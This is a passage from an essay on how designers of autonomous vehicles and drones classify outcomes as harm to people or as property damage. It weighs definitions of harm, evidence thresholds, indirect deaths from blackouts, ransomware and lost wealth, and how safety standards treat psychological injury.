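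where "without *e*" refers to the closest possible world in which *e* does not happen. The account concerns overall harm. As *Some acts really harm* notes, a parent who holds a struggling child still for a vaccination harms the child in some respect, but probably not all things considered. A designer has to choose between these senses before a robot can decide whether restraining someone counts as harm.

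Suppose an uncrewed aircraft crashes into a family's house while everyone is out. The family is worse off than it would otherwise have been, so on the comparative account the crash harms people. The same is true of most property damage, because most property has an owner. A designer who applied the account literally would put a broken fence panel in the same tier as a broken leg, leaving the property tier almost empty.

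A tier for human harm that is separate from property therefore needs a further restriction. A designer could list the states that count as harm. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, quote such a list from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman: pain, mental or physical discomfort, disease, deformity, disability and death. They object that someone who steals half of a lottery winner's jackpot arguably harms the winner, even though having half a jackpot is not a bad state. A designer could instead set a minimum size. Hanna mentions a version of the comparative account in which an event is harmful only if it makes things worse by at least a certain amount. A third option is to restrict the tier to harm to the body.

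| What the human-harm tier covers | Destroyed home, nobody inside | Bruised shin |
|---|---|---|
| Anything that leaves a person worse off | Human harm | Human harm |
| The states on Harman's list | Human harm only through later effects, such as discomfort | Human harm |
| Losses above a set size | Human harm | Probably not human harm |
| Injury to the body | Property damage | Human harm |

Nobody in this example disputes that the house is destroyed or that the shin is bruised. But an aircraft that had to cause one or the other would bruise the shin under the size restriction and destroy the house under the bodily one.

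Attempts at a complete classification face the same difficulty. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* aims for mutually exclusive categories. But a destroyed home could count as a failure of the built environment (classed as non-human harm), a loss of assets (human and financial), or displacement (human and physical). The paper acknowledges that any taxonomy of harm embeds value judgments, and it rates how 11 ethical theories regard each category. By its ratings, ten of the theories condemn physical harm directly, but only five condemn financial harm directly, and the other six do so conditionally. Other readers might score the theories differently, but these ratings suggest that moral theories disagree about the kind of loss that is excluded when harm is limited to bodily harm.

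Designers could defend the bodily restriction by arguing that injuries are permanent and that money can replace property, but a bruise heals in a couple of weeks, and a family without insurance may never replace its home. Permanence is a reason to rank lasting losses above temporary ones, which is a different division from the one between injury and property damage. Designers might argue instead that sensors can detect a body in the aircraft's path but can't tell what a house means to the people who live in it. That is a good engineering reason for a simple rule, but somebody still has to decide how many bad labels to accept for the sake of simplicity.

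A stronger defence is that people's bodies matter equally, even though some people own far more than others. If financial losses counted as human harm, and larger losses counted for more, machines might learn to steer away from expensive houses and towards cheap ones. This is plainly a moral reason to keep the tiers apart, and a serious one that may be enough to justify the restriction in many settings.

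Someone could still argue that the meaning of "harm" settles the matter. Philippa Foot argued that anyone who accepts that a remark causes offence by indicating a lack of respect must also accept that it is rude. By analogy, anyone who accepts that the family is worse off must accept that the crash harmed them. A common reply to Foot uses the example of "lewd". A person can agree that something is an overt sexual display and see nothing bad about it, so accepting the description doesn't commit them to condemning it as lewd.

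The analogy is even weaker for tiers. A person can agree that losing a home is harm in the ordinary sense but deny that it belongs in a tier that outranks the lives of any number of animals. Hanna makes a similar point in defending the comparative account against some critics, who say it fails to explain why harm has special moral importance. He answers that the account concerns only what makes events harmful, and that working out how much each harm matters may also require theories of well-being, desert and rights. Assigning an outcome to a tier is a claim about how much it matters, so even a perfect definition of harm would not tell the designer which tier to choose.

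### Harm by omission

Philosophers are far from having a perfect definition of harm. In 2012 Ben Bradley called the notion a "Frankensteinian jumble" and recommended that moral theorists replace it with better-behaved ones.

One difficulty for the simple comparative account of harm is preemption, in which something else would have caused the same loss anyway. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) describe a military drone that must choose whether to bomb one of two neighbouring camps, without knowing which shelters refugees and which belongs to rebels who are about to kill them all. It bombs the refugees by mistake. They would have died anyway, so on that account the bombing did not harm them. Few people would accept a label that left those deaths out of the human-harm tier.

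The other is omission. In Bradley's example, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so Batman seems to have harmed him. Bradley finds this implausible because Batman merely failed to benefit Robin. Hanna accepts that Batman harmed Robin, at least if Batman would otherwise have handed the clubs over, but says the harm is very small.

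Two groups of computer scientists have tried to repair the concept with causal models, which are sets of equations that describe how some variables in a situation depend on others. Both compare what happened with a baseline that the user of the definition supplies.

Beckers and colleagues use a default utility *d*, a level of well-being that serves as the reference point. An action harms someone if two conditions hold:

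- The person's utility in the actual outcome is below *d*.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one.

Their definition of causation can hold some facts fixed while varying the action, so it can count the bombing as the cause of the refugees' deaths despite the planned attack.

Richens and colleagues use a default action instead. When the consequences are certain, their measure reduces to

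harm = max(0, *U*(default action) − *U*(actual action))

where *U* is the person's utility. Under uncertainty, they average this quantity over what might have happened if the agent had taken the default action.

Both groups apply their definitions to the golf clubs. Suppose having the clubs is worth 1 to Robin and not having them is worth 0.

| Definition | Robin has no claim to the clubs | Robin is owed or expects the clubs |
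|---|---|---|
| Simple comparative account | Harm | Harm |
| Beckers and colleagues | No harm (default utility 0) | Harm (default utility 1) |
| Richens and colleagues | No harm (default action: keep the clubs) | Harm of 1 (default action: hand them over) |

For the last column, Beckers and colleagues imagine that Robin is a professional golfer's caddy who receives a new set of clubs every season. Richens and colleagues imagine a shop clerk who withholds clubs a customer has already paid for. In both papers, the formula gives the intuitive answer once someone enters the right default, which reflects what one person can reasonably expect from another.

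Beckers and colleagues illustrate this with a diner who leaves no tip. The causal structure is the same as in the golf case, and the utilities can be the same too. They conclude that the diner harms an American waiter, whose income depends on tips, but not a waiter in a European country where nobody expects a tip. Local customs are facts, but somebody still has to decide that customs should set the default, rather than, say, what the waiter needs to live on. Beckers and colleagues offer no general recipe for choosing the default and regard this flexibility as an advantage. Richens and colleagues also leave the choice to the practitioner.

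Defaults like these would matter in a ranked system because they could change what it does even when the facts are the same. Suppose a delivery drone could reach a heart-attack victim with a defibrillator, but only by flying through a shop window. If the default is that drones carry on with their deliveries, failing to help does not count as harm to a person, so the drone leaves the window intact. If the default is that they help when they can, failing to help goes in the top tier, so the drone breaks the window.

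The set of alternatives also affects the verdict. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car finds a stationary car ahead and swerves into a safety fence, injuring its occupant, Bob. Hitting the other car would have injured him more severely. They assign a utility of 1 to Bob being uninjured, 0.5 to the fence injury and 0 to the worse injury. If the only options were hitting the fence and hitting the stationary car, the self-driving car harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him, because the alternative was worse. Bob replies that the car should have alerted him and that he would have steered around the obstacle. The manufacturer left that option out because drivers get ten seconds to respond and the crash was eight seconds away. If the alert is included and Bob is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him. The definition doesn't settle the dispute, but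 it shows precisely where Bob and the manufacturer disagree.

Comparative definitions are also hard to express with a function *c* that assigns tiers to outcomes alone. Richens and colleagues compare two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. The other cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have an 80% recovery rate, but 10% of patients given the second treatment die when they would have lived untreated, and the first treatment causes no such deaths. A death is the same outcome under either treatment, so a function that receives only the outcome must assign it the same tier. The designer must either add a baseline to the function or decide that the difference doesn't matter.

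Bradley's pessimism may go too far. *Doing Away with Skepticism about Harm* (2025) examines several arguments for giving up the concept and finds none convincing. But the concept's defenders have not agreed on a definition. Carlson calls the comparative account probably the most widely held, but argues that it is incompatible with the moral relevance of harm. LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) presents new work by Adam Wingårdh, who calls counterfactual accounts dominant and thinks the objections from special cases have limited force, but raises another objection. Zhou, in a survey of the field, still finds significant disagreements about what counts as harm, so designers can't simply look up the answer.

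### How much evidence a label needs

The runway and landing examples showed that one label can reverse a machine's choice. Such labels matter in politics too. Tahzib, in *What is the explanatory role of the harm principle and other mid-level normative principles?*, discusses John Stuart Mill's principle that the state may interfere with people's choices only to prevent harm to others. Under that principle, the law may not restrict anything classed as harmless, so people have a strong motive to argue about what counts as harmless.

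When a label has consequences, somebody must also decide how much evidence it needs. Philosophers of science discuss this as "inductive risk", an idea that Richard Rudner explored in the 1950s and Heather Douglas later revived. Anyone who accepts or rejects a hypothesis might be wrong, and how much evidence they should require depends on how bad each mistake would be. In Alexandrova's example, relatively little evidence can be enough to accept that a drug causes heart attacks, because the side effect is so grave.

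Labels for a machine work in the same way. Suppose that an aircraft's camera gives a probability *p* that a field contains a person. Let *M* be the cost of missing someone who is there, and *F* the cost of avoiding a field that is really empty. If the designer wants to minimise the expected cost of mistakes, the planner should label the field "may hit people" when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

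The threshold is 1% if missing a person is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and 10% if it is 9 times as bad. A field with a 5% chance of containing a person gets the label in the first case but not in the second. Two designers who choose these different ratios can still agree about the camera, the probability and the meaning of harm.

A strict ranking makes this problem harder. If no amount of property damage outweighs harm to a person, and a false alarm damages only property, then no finite ratio of *M* to *F* is high enough and the threshold falls to zero. Almost every landing site has some tiny chance of containing a person, so almost every site gets the label and the top tier no longer distinguishes between them. A designer could give the comparison step the probabilities themselves, but then a one-in-a-billion difference in probability would outweigh any amount of property damage. In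 practice, the designer will probably set a threshold above zero, which accepts a small risk to people in order to protect property. The ranking officially forbids that trade-off in the comparison step, but the designer has made it in the classification step.

Alexandrova stresses that mixed claims involve values in a different way from inductive risk. A scientist with complete evidence would have no risk of error to weigh, but would still need to define "harm". Likewise, a perfect camera would solve the problem of the field but would not help with the destroyed home.

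### Clear cases, expert definitions and ordinary inputs

Critics of the argument can rightly point out that most labels are not in dispute, which limits its conclusion. If a car is about to hit a pedestrian, the label is the same on every account of harm, and the designer has not taken a controversial stand. But a label that everyone agrees on can still depend on values. Alexandrova observes that some measures of child well-being hold up on all the major theories of well-being, or at least researchers hope so. She says this gives them objectivity "on the cheap", since nobody has to choose between the theories. Easy labels similarly don't require the designer to choose between accounts of harm.

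How often real emergencies involve outcomes that are hard to classify is an empirical question. In two of the three Ethan scenarios, the choice depended on how the designers classified runway lights or damaged infrastructure. Three hand-written scenarios can't show how common such cases are, but they suggest that the problem isn't confined to philosophers' examples. Ethan also reasons about ethics only when its ordinary plans run out, so it will do so mostly in unusual situations.

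Others would leave classification to medicine or law, because doctors know what injuries do to people and legislatures have the authority to define terms. Alexandrova calls this a division of labour, in which scientists look after facts and somebody else looks after values. She rejects it partly because value judgments recur throughout a study, down to small details of measurement. They also recur throughout the programming of a machine. Even if a statute ranked "personal injury" above "damage to property", a programmer would still have to choose the distance at which a person counts as being in danger, or the probability at which an empty-looking field counts as occupied.

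The professions do not share a single definition of harm either. The World Health Organization's 1946 definition of health is "complete physical, mental and social wellbeing", which would arguably make the loss of a home a health matter. A surgeon who grades wounds means something narrower, and psychologists have come to use "harm" more broadly over time. Lawyers also need the term defined. Beckers and colleagues report that the proposal for Europe's AI Act mentions "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times, and that stakeholders told the European Commission that defining the word was important.

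Expertise still helps. Alexandrova argues that scientists can learn about values from the facts they know. For example, developmental psychologists consider attachment crucial to children's well-being because they have seen what institutions do to orphans. Similarly, a trauma doctor who knows which injuries lead to lasting disability would probably draw better lines between tiers than a programmer would. And a definition that a parliament has debated has more authority than one written by an engineer. These are good reasons to let doctors or parliaments make the decision, but it is a value judgment whoever makes it.

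Engineers can also object that every specification has inputs. A proof about a car's brakes assumes a figure for the grip of the road, and nobody calls that figure a hidden value judgment. Being an input is not suspicious in itself, but people find and correct mistakes in a harm label differently. If the figure for grip is too high, the car will take longer to stop than predicted, and engineers can discover the error on a test track. No measurement will reveal that the label for a destroyed home is wrong, because the machine will do exactly what its designers predicted. People who think it chose badly will have to argue for a different label. Engineers have long made value judgments of this kind, for example when they set a bridge's safety margin, which reflects a view about how much risk is acceptable.

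### Three meanings of "hidden"

Critics often complain that formal systems hide their value judgments. They could mean that a judgment is unstated, that the system's makers present it as technical, or that it lies outside the proof. A system can have any one of these faults, if they are faults, without the others.

Alexandrova calls the danger of leaving a value judgment unstated "inattention". Her example is a British Treasury economist who declared, "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!" and did not seem to realise that there was anything to justify. She adds that a scientific formalism can hide a value so well that uncovering it takes a great deal of work. The reason Ethan ranks airport hardware above the aircraft itself is also unstated, and Dennis and colleagues could fix that by writing it down.

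A value judgment can also be stated openly and still look like a technical matter. *Is Well-being a Number?* accuses psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, of turning a philosophical question about the nature of well-being into a technical one. Bremner and colleagues were open about shortening their robot's safety distance to suit the arena, but a reader could still mistake the new figure for a detail of the apparatus. Readers would need a moral reason for the figure, or an admission that there wasn't one, rather than more documentation of the same kind.

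Every label is outside the proof, however openly its makers have argued for it. The German ethics commission was open about its doubts over how to label a city's power grid, and it did not present the question as an engineering one. If a carmaker formally verified its software against the commission's ranking, that label would still be outside the proof, just like one that a programmer had chosen quickly and never mentioned to anyone.

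## Property damage that leads to human harm

Germany's ethics commission had doubts about rule 7, which puts people before property, because property damage can also injure people. An oil spill from a road tanker or a blackout in a big city might injure far more people than the collision the car avoided. The commission conceded that a car can't consistently minimise personal injury unless its software estimates the injuries that property damage will cause and takes them into account.

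The commission adopted the rule anyway, without requiring that estimate. It argued that engineers can implement this rule now and that it offers the greatest reduction in accidents in most cases, which makes it preferable to a better rule they can't yet build.

### How good the commission's defence is

This was a reasonable argument for a car in 2017. The commission noted that no vehicle could yet reliably assess the impact of an accident and weigh different kinds of harm. If a car had half a second to predict the consequences of hitting a roadside cabinet, the prediction would be mostly guesswork, and a wrong one could send the car into a pedestrian. Also, most of the things a car might hit instead of a person are hedges, walls and parked cars, and damage to them rarely injures anyone later.

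The weak point is the phrase "in most cases", because a rule can work in most emergencies and still cause more harm than it prevents. Suppose the rule saves one life in each of 999 emergencies, but in the thousandth it sends a car into equipment whose failure blacks out a city and kills 2,000 people. The rule works 99.9% of the time but causes about twice as many deaths as it prevents. These numbers are invented, and a single car is very unlikely to bring down a metropolitan grid, because grid operators plan for the loss of any one major component. So the rule may well prevent more harm than it causes on the roads. But this depends on how rare and how deadly the exceptions are, and the commission estimated neither. The same rule would be riskier for an uncrewed aircraft, which can come down on a power line.

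Feasibility is also a matter of degree. Tankers in Europe carry orange plates that identify dangerous cargo, and maps show where substations are. Designers could have programmed the car to treat both as if there were people inside. This approach is crude, but it covers both of the commission's examples without predicting consequences. The defence of rule 7 also depends on the state of the art, so it weakens as prediction improves and supports the rule as an interim measure.

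The commentary may already contain such a limit. It gives priority to avoiding personal injury over avoiding property damage "in the context of appraisable consequential damage". On one reading, this priority applies only where somebody can estimate the knock-on damage, which might exclude a blackout. Rule 7 itself has no such condition, apart from a general reference to what is technologically feasible, so a manufacturer following its wording would classify the grid as property.

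### Three rules for counting consequences

A designer who wants to do better has to decide which later injuries turn damage to property into harm to people. Three possible rules are:

- **Contact rule:** count only the injuries that the machine causes by bodily contact.
- **Foreseeability rule:** also count injuries that a competent designer would expect to follow from the damage.
- **Expected-death rule:** count every expected death, however unlikely or indirect, so that a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing someone counts as 0.001 deaths.

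| Outcome | Contact rule | Foreseeability rule | Expected-death rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car hits a pedestrian | Human harm | Human harm | Human harm |
| Car ruptures a tanker beside houses | Property damage | Human harm | Human harm |
| Aircraft blacks out a city | Property damage | Human harm | Human harm |
| Aircraft destroys an empty $500 million factory | Property damage | Probably property damage | Human harm (about 4.6 deaths) |
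| Car breaks a $1,000 fence | Property damage | Property damage | Human harm (about 0.00001 deaths) |

The figures for the factory and the fence come from economists' disputed estimates of how many deaths result from a loss of wealth.

The contact rule is the easiest to program, because sensors can detect a body in the machine's path. It is hard to defend on moral grounds, because someone who cuts the power cable to a ventilator harms the patient without touching them. The distinction between doing harm and allowing it does not support the rule either, since a machine that wrecks a substation has acted. The best argument for the contact rule is that predictions of a collision are far more reliable than predictions of what happens afterwards.

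The foreseeability rule is closer to how people ordinarily assign blame. But designers foresee different things, and what they can foresee changes with the evidence. A new study could move the same blackout from the property tier to the top tier, so designers have a reason to look at the research.

### Deaths after a hurricane and during cyberattacks

Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017 and caused an estimated $90 billion in damage. In early December the official death toll was 64. For *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (2018), Kishore, Marqués and colleagues surveyed 3,299 randomly chosen households in early 2018, asking who had died. They calculated the death rate from the storm to the end of December and compared it with the official rate for the same months of 2016. The difference corresponded to 4,645 excess deaths.

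That estimate is very uncertain because the households reported only 38 deaths after the storm. The 95% confidence interval runs from 793 to 8,498, and even its lower bound is about 12 times the official count. The households went without electricity for 84 days on average, and 9.5% reported trouble with breathing equipment that needed power. The households attributed about a third of the deaths to delayed or prevented medical care, and nearly one in ten directly to the hurricane. Kishore and colleagues could not check these attributions.

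The Puerto Rican government commissioned a separate study from George Washington University. Santos-Burgoa, Sandberg and colleagues (2018), in *Differential and persistent risk of excess mortality from Hurricane Maria*, used a method that does not depend on the certified cause of death. They estimated 2,975 excess deaths over six months, with a 95% interval of 2,658 to 3,290, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Report Maria Death Toll Upped to Nearly 3000 in Puerto Rico* (2018). The interval is much narrower than the survey's, but the estimate depends on how many people were still on the island. A summary on the data repository HydroShare gives about 1,200 deaths if the researchers used census figures for the population and about 3,000 if they allowed for people who had left, the version they preferred. *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* describes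 a later review of the estimates that arrived at 3,000 to 3,500.

The gap between 64 and roughly 3,000 comes partly from different ways of counting deaths. Puerto Rico's forensic institute had to confirm every disaster death, and death certificates often miss disaster deaths caused by a worsening chronic illness or delayed treatment. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, by contrast, counts deaths that result from the loss of necessary medical services. Poor paperwork also contributed. *Hurricane María and Public Health in Puerto Rico* attributes this partly to doctors' unfamiliarity with how to certify deaths after a disaster.

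A designer can't use Hurricane Maria to estimate how many people one broken substation would kill, because the storm took out power, water, roads and telephones together, and some of its victims drowned or died under collapsed buildings. Maria does show that the later deaths can greatly outnumber the ones officials notice at the time.

Ransomware attacks on hospitals are a cleaner test, because criminals lock the computers without touching a patient or breaking any equipment. In *Hacked to Pieces*, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay linked 74 attacks that hit 163 American hospitals between 2016 and 2021 to claims data from Medicare, the public insurance mainly for people over 65. They focused on patients who were already in hospital when an attack was discovered, because the hospital could not have chosen them in response to it. They compared these patients' death rate with that of patients who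 had left in the previous five weeks. The patients still in hospital were probably sicker anyway, so the researchers subtracted the same difference in death rates at hospitals in the same state that were not attacked.

The in-hospital death rate rose by 0.77 percentage points, or 20.7%, about one extra death for every 130 of these patients. The result fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (P = 0.07). Compared with hospitals attacked later, the rise was 1.2 points, or 36%. These figures come from a draft. Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026) quotes the abstract of the final version, which gives an increase of 34 to 38%.

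Two other results in the draft suggest less harm. Neighbouring hospitals took in most of the displaced patients without a rise in their own death rates, so spare capacity nearby seems to have limited the harm. Deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital did not show a similar rise either. Some of the patients who died during an attack might otherwise have died within weeks, in which case the attacks shortened lives by less than the main figure suggests, or the 30-day measure may just be noisier.

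McGlave and colleagues did not think their main result was obvious in advance. They cite a large body of research on overtreatment in American hospitals, which implies that patients might not be harmed if a hospital does less for a while. So a well-informed designer could reasonably have put a hospital's computers in the property tier before the study, but that choice would have been much harder to justify afterwards.

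### Deaths from lost wealth

People can also die because they or others have become poorer. People with less money spend less on doctors, medicines and other things that protect them, so slightly more of them die. The "mortality cost of expenditures" is an estimate of the financial loss that leads to one statistical death, meaning one expected death across a population, with no identified victim. The decision scientist Ralph Keeney built the first formal model in 1990 and estimated one death for every $7.25 million in costs, in 1980 dollars.

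Broughel and Viscusi (2017), in *Death by Regulation*, review the objections to estimates of this kind. Keeney's first model drew conclusions about individuals from data on neighbourhoods, a fault he corrected in 1997. A harder problem is that poor people may die younger for reasons other than poverty. Illness reduces earnings, and education affects both income and health. When critics of one later study added more controls to its cross-country data, the link between income and health shrank to a tenth of its original size and was no longer statistically significant.

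Broughel and Viscusi accept that estimates from such correlations probably exaggerate how deadly a loss is. They prefer a formula that avoids the correlations:

*K* = *V* / *m*

*K* is the loss that leads to one statistical death. *V* is the value of a statistical life, the total people are willing to pay for many small reductions in risk that add up to one death avoided. *m* is the share of each additional dollar of income that people spend on health.

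They use the US Department of Transportation's figure of $9.4 million for *V*. To get *m*, they multiply the share of income spent on health care, between 10.9% and 17.8%, by 0.7, because health spending rises more slowly than income. That puts *m* between about 0.076 and 0.125, and *K* between $75.4 million and $123.2 million. If *m* is 0.1, for example, a population that loses $94 million cuts its health spending by $9.4 million, which is the amount people pay to prevent one death.

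In their example, a regulation that costs $754 million leads to 10 expected deaths at the lower figure for *K*. *The Mortality Cost of Expenditures* (Broughel and Viscusi, 2021) raises the range for *K* to $83.1 million to $133.8 million for 2019, with a midpoint of $108.5 million. At these figures, the loss of the $500 million factory leads to between 3.7 and 6 expected deaths.

The formula avoids relying on a doubtful correlation, but it assumes that cutting health spending by the amount people pay to save one life causes one death, which is also doubtful. If people cut care that wasn't helping them, nobody dies as a result. The overtreatment research that made the effect of ransomware hard to predict is a reason to take this possibility seriously. In the other direction, Broughel and Viscusi regard $123.2 million as almost certainly too high, because they leave out spending on food, housing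 and everything else that protects health as a side effect. The uncertainty is probably much wider than their range.

More direct evidence is mixed. Among the studies Broughel and Viscusi review, one found that mortality fell by 2% in American counties four or more years after a Native American casino opened and brought in money. One study of Swedish lottery players found that winners were less likely to die, but another found no effect of wealth on adult deaths. Broughel and Viscusi reply that most of the studies without an effect cover only a few years, look only at adults or leave out mental health. Their reply is fair, but it also makes their own claim harder to test. Gugushvili and Wiborg (2024), in *Wealth and mortality among late-middle-aged individuals in Norway*, add that the effect is hard to isolate because people differ in personality and genes, which could affect both how rich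 they become and how long they live.

Large losses of wealth probably kill some people, but how many is very uncertain. The effect can still be large enough to matter. One study of a proposed ban on harvesting oysters in the Gulf of Mexico used Keeney's 1997 estimate to calculate that the fishermen's lost income would cause 8 to 12 deaths a year, while the ban would prevent about 17 deaths a year from food poisoning. Broughel and Viscusi's larger *K* would reduce the estimated deaths from lost income by roughly two-thirds or more. In 1992 the White House budget office used the same argument to hold up a rule on air contaminants at work, saying that the rule's cost might kill more people than the rule would save. Congress called two of the office's analysts to testify.

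The dollar value of property damage is a poor predictor of the deaths that follow. At one death per $108.5 million, the $90 billion of damage from Maria would predict about 830 deaths, far below the preferred estimates of about 3,000. Those estimates also cover only six months, whereas the wealth effect would mostly take years to appear. Many of the victims seem to have died because they lost electricity and medical care, and the cost of replacing a power line doesn't measure how much people depended on it.

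### What happens to the property tier

Under the expected-death rule, almost everything that looks like property damage moves into the top tier. Let *D*(*a*) be the number of people that option *a* is expected to kill directly, and *L*(*a*) the value of the property it destroys. Leaving aside blackouts and the like, the amount of harm in the top tier becomes

*h*₁(*a*) = *D*(*a*) + *L*(*a*) / *K*

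Any loss above zero now counts as harm to people. The broken fence contributes about 0.00001 deaths, and it would do so even if the economists were wrong about wealth, because repairs are dangerous too. Viscusi and Zeckhauser observe that cleaning up a single contaminated site can take thousands of hours of work with heavy earth-moving equipment. Mending a fence is much safer, but driving to it still carries some risk.

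The formula also turns the strict ranking back into a weighted sum, in which one death counts the same as *K* dollars of damage. Suppose an aircraft must either kill one person or destroy an empty building worth $200 million. With *K* at $108.5 million, the building counts as 1.84 deaths, so the aircraft kills the person, even though the ranking was meant to put people before property. A $100 million building counts as 1.2 deaths at the lower end of the published range for *K* and 0.75 at the upper end, so the choice depends on which value the designer uses.

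Someone who believes the estimates might accept this, since 1.84 deaths are worse than one. That position is coherent, but it is a reason to replace the strict ranking with a weighted sum and defend that choice openly. A weighted sum also raises the question of whose losses count for more, which a property tier lets designers avoid. One of the studies Broughel and Viscusi cite puts *K* about twice as high for the richest fifth of the population as for the poorest fifth, so a dollar lost by a poor family would count for about twice as much as a dollar lost by a rich one.

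The contact rule avoids all of this, but it puts damage to the power grid in the same tier as damage to a fence. A car that followed the rule would black out a city to avoid bruising a pedestrian. Even when the size of the damage broke a tie, it would be measured in money, which is a poor guide to how many people would die as a result.

### Where to stop counting

Designers who want to keep a property tier without ignoring blackouts need a cut-off somewhere between these rules. They could set it by probability, by time or by the number of causal steps.

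A probability cut-off might exclude any death with less than a 1% chance of happening, but the designer has to specify whether that means the death of a particular person or of anyone at all. Suppose a blackout gives each of a million residents an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of dying. Each resident's risk is far below 1%, but the expected toll is 10 and at least one death is almost certain. The same problem arises with the ransomware result, where an extra risk of 0.77 percentage points is below the cut-off for each patient but amounts to more than two expected extra deaths among 300 such patients.

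A limit on each person's risk could be justified because people constantly impose tiny risks on one another, for example by driving, and nobody can reasonably object to a risk that small. A limit on the chance that anyone dies suits a designer who cares about how many people are killed. The German commission's reasoning favours the second view. When it discusses choices between people, it says that programming to minimise the number of victims could be justified if nobody yet knows who they will be and every road user's risk falls equally, and it compares this to vaccination. If unidentified victims matter there, it would be odd to leave out the victims of a blackout because nobody can name them.

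However, a limit on the chance that anyone dies does little to keep expensive buildings out of the top tier. With *K* at $108.5 million, any loss above about $1.1 million carries at least a 1% chance of one or more deaths, and for the factory the chance is 99%. A designer who believes these figures would need another reason to exclude the deaths.

A time limit is a more promising way to decide which deaths to count. A limit of six months would include most of the deaths that researchers have linked to Hurricane Maria and leave out most deaths from lost wealth, which result from long-term stress and the circumstances in which children grow up. A limit of 30 days would be too short for Puerto Rico, where death rates stayed high until at least the end of December. The justification for a limit has to be that predictions get worse with time and that other people have a chance to restore the power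 or compensate the owner, not that later deaths matter less. The second reason depends on whether that help arrives, and many households in Puerto Rico still had no electricity when surveyors visited four or five months after the storm. On this reasoning, a wrecked substation could count as property damage in a city with good repair crews and as human harm in a city without them.

Causal steps are the hardest to use, because their number depends on how the chain is described. "The substation fails and the patient dies" has one step. If the description includes the ventilator, the backup battery and the nurse who can't reach the ward because the lifts have stopped, the same death is four or five steps away. People who call a death remote often seem to mean something else, such as that its cause is in doubt. In 2020 a ransomware attack on a Düsseldorf hospital led to a 78-year-old woman being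 diverted to a more distant hospital, where she died. The police eventually concluded that they could not establish a causal link. That standard makes sense for convicting someone of killing a particular person, but a designer choosing between options in advance needs only the probabilities, which can be estimated well even when nobody can ever tell which patients the attack killed.

People may also mean that somebody else's decision came between the damage and the harm. A patient whose ventilator stops in a blackout has made no decision, whereas a loss of wealth kills partly through what people choose to give up. This difference would be a principled reason to count the blackout as human harm but not the damage to the factory. That reasoning is convincing for shareholders who lose a little on a factory, but less so for a family that stops buying medicine because its uninsured home has burned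 down.

A designer could combine these limits and count any death that is reasonably likely somewhere in the population, happens within six months and doesn't depend on how people adjust their spending. Damage to the power grid would then go in the top tier, while damage to the factory or the fence would stay in the property tier. Most people would probably agree with those labels. But the designer may well have picked the limits because they produce those labels, in which case the limits record the designer's judgment and provide no independent support for it.

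## Psychological injury

Some emergencies cause psychological illness without physical injury. A cyclist narrowly missed by a runaway van may be physically unhurt but have nightmares and avoid roads for years. A designer could count that illness as human harm, put it in a lower tier or leave it out. Technical standards and courts differ on which is right.

### What the standards count as harm

ISO 26262 is the main international safety standard for electronic systems in road vehicles. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) quotes its definition of harm, "physical injury or damage to the health of persons", and notes that this excludes property damage, even to the car itself. The wording is ambiguous about mental illness. Post-traumatic stress disorder counts as harm if "physical" applies only to "injury", but not if it applies to the whole phrase.

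Engineers seem to prefer the narrow reading. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) shortens the definition to "physical injury or damage of persons", leaving out "health". In *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) summarize the established technical view as "physical harm", but add that it is coming under scrutiny. So Drechsler and Plump followed common practice in limiting "serious harm" to serious physical harm.

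ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for writers of safety standards, once used nearly the same phrase. Electropedia, an online vocabulary of technical terms, quotes the 1999 edition, which defined harm to people as "physical injury or damage to the health of people". The current edition, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), drops "physical" but otherwise keeps the definition. Its foreword lists the main changes but not this one. ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, now has the same wording as the 2014 guide, and Outsourced Pharma (2021) calls the change in its definition of harm "subtle, but very important". ISO 26262 kept the word "physical" in its 2018 edition.

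Under ISO 26262, a risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts", and Guide 51 ties tolerable risk to "the current values of society". Neither document's definition of harm refers to such values, although one adjective there may decide whether a mental illness counts as harm.

BS 8611, a British standard on the ethical design of robots, explicitly covers psychological harm. In *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, Luckcuck (2021) explains the standard's term "ethical harm" as anything likely to compromise psychological, societal or environmental well-being. According to the standard's publisher, BSI (2023), ethical hazards include psychological and social hazards as well as physical ones, but the safety elements belong in other standards. In an earlier description, *Robots and robotic devices*, BSI adds that most physical hazards also create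 psychological ones, through fear and stress.

| Document | Does lasting trauma count as harm? |
|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Only if "physical" does not limit "damage to the health of persons" |
| ISO/IEC Guide 51, 1999 edition | Only on the same reading |
| ISO/IEC Guide 51, 2014 edition | Yes, as damage to health |
| BS 8611 | Yes, as "ethical harm" |

An engineer who follows both ISO 26262 and BS 8611 could assess a cyclist's broken leg under the first and the cyclist's nightmares under the second. Separate assessments work for a list of hazards, but a machine with ranked tiers has to compare the two injuries, so somebody must decide which ranks higher.

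Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe physical harm as the traditional concern of safety engineering, but their principle of avoiding unjustified harm also covers psychological harm "such as addiction, anxiety, or trauma". Nolte and colleagues treat harm more broadly, as the violation of something that affected people value, such as physical well-being or mobility. People rank their values differently, so on this account a designer can't classify trauma without choosing whose ranking to use.

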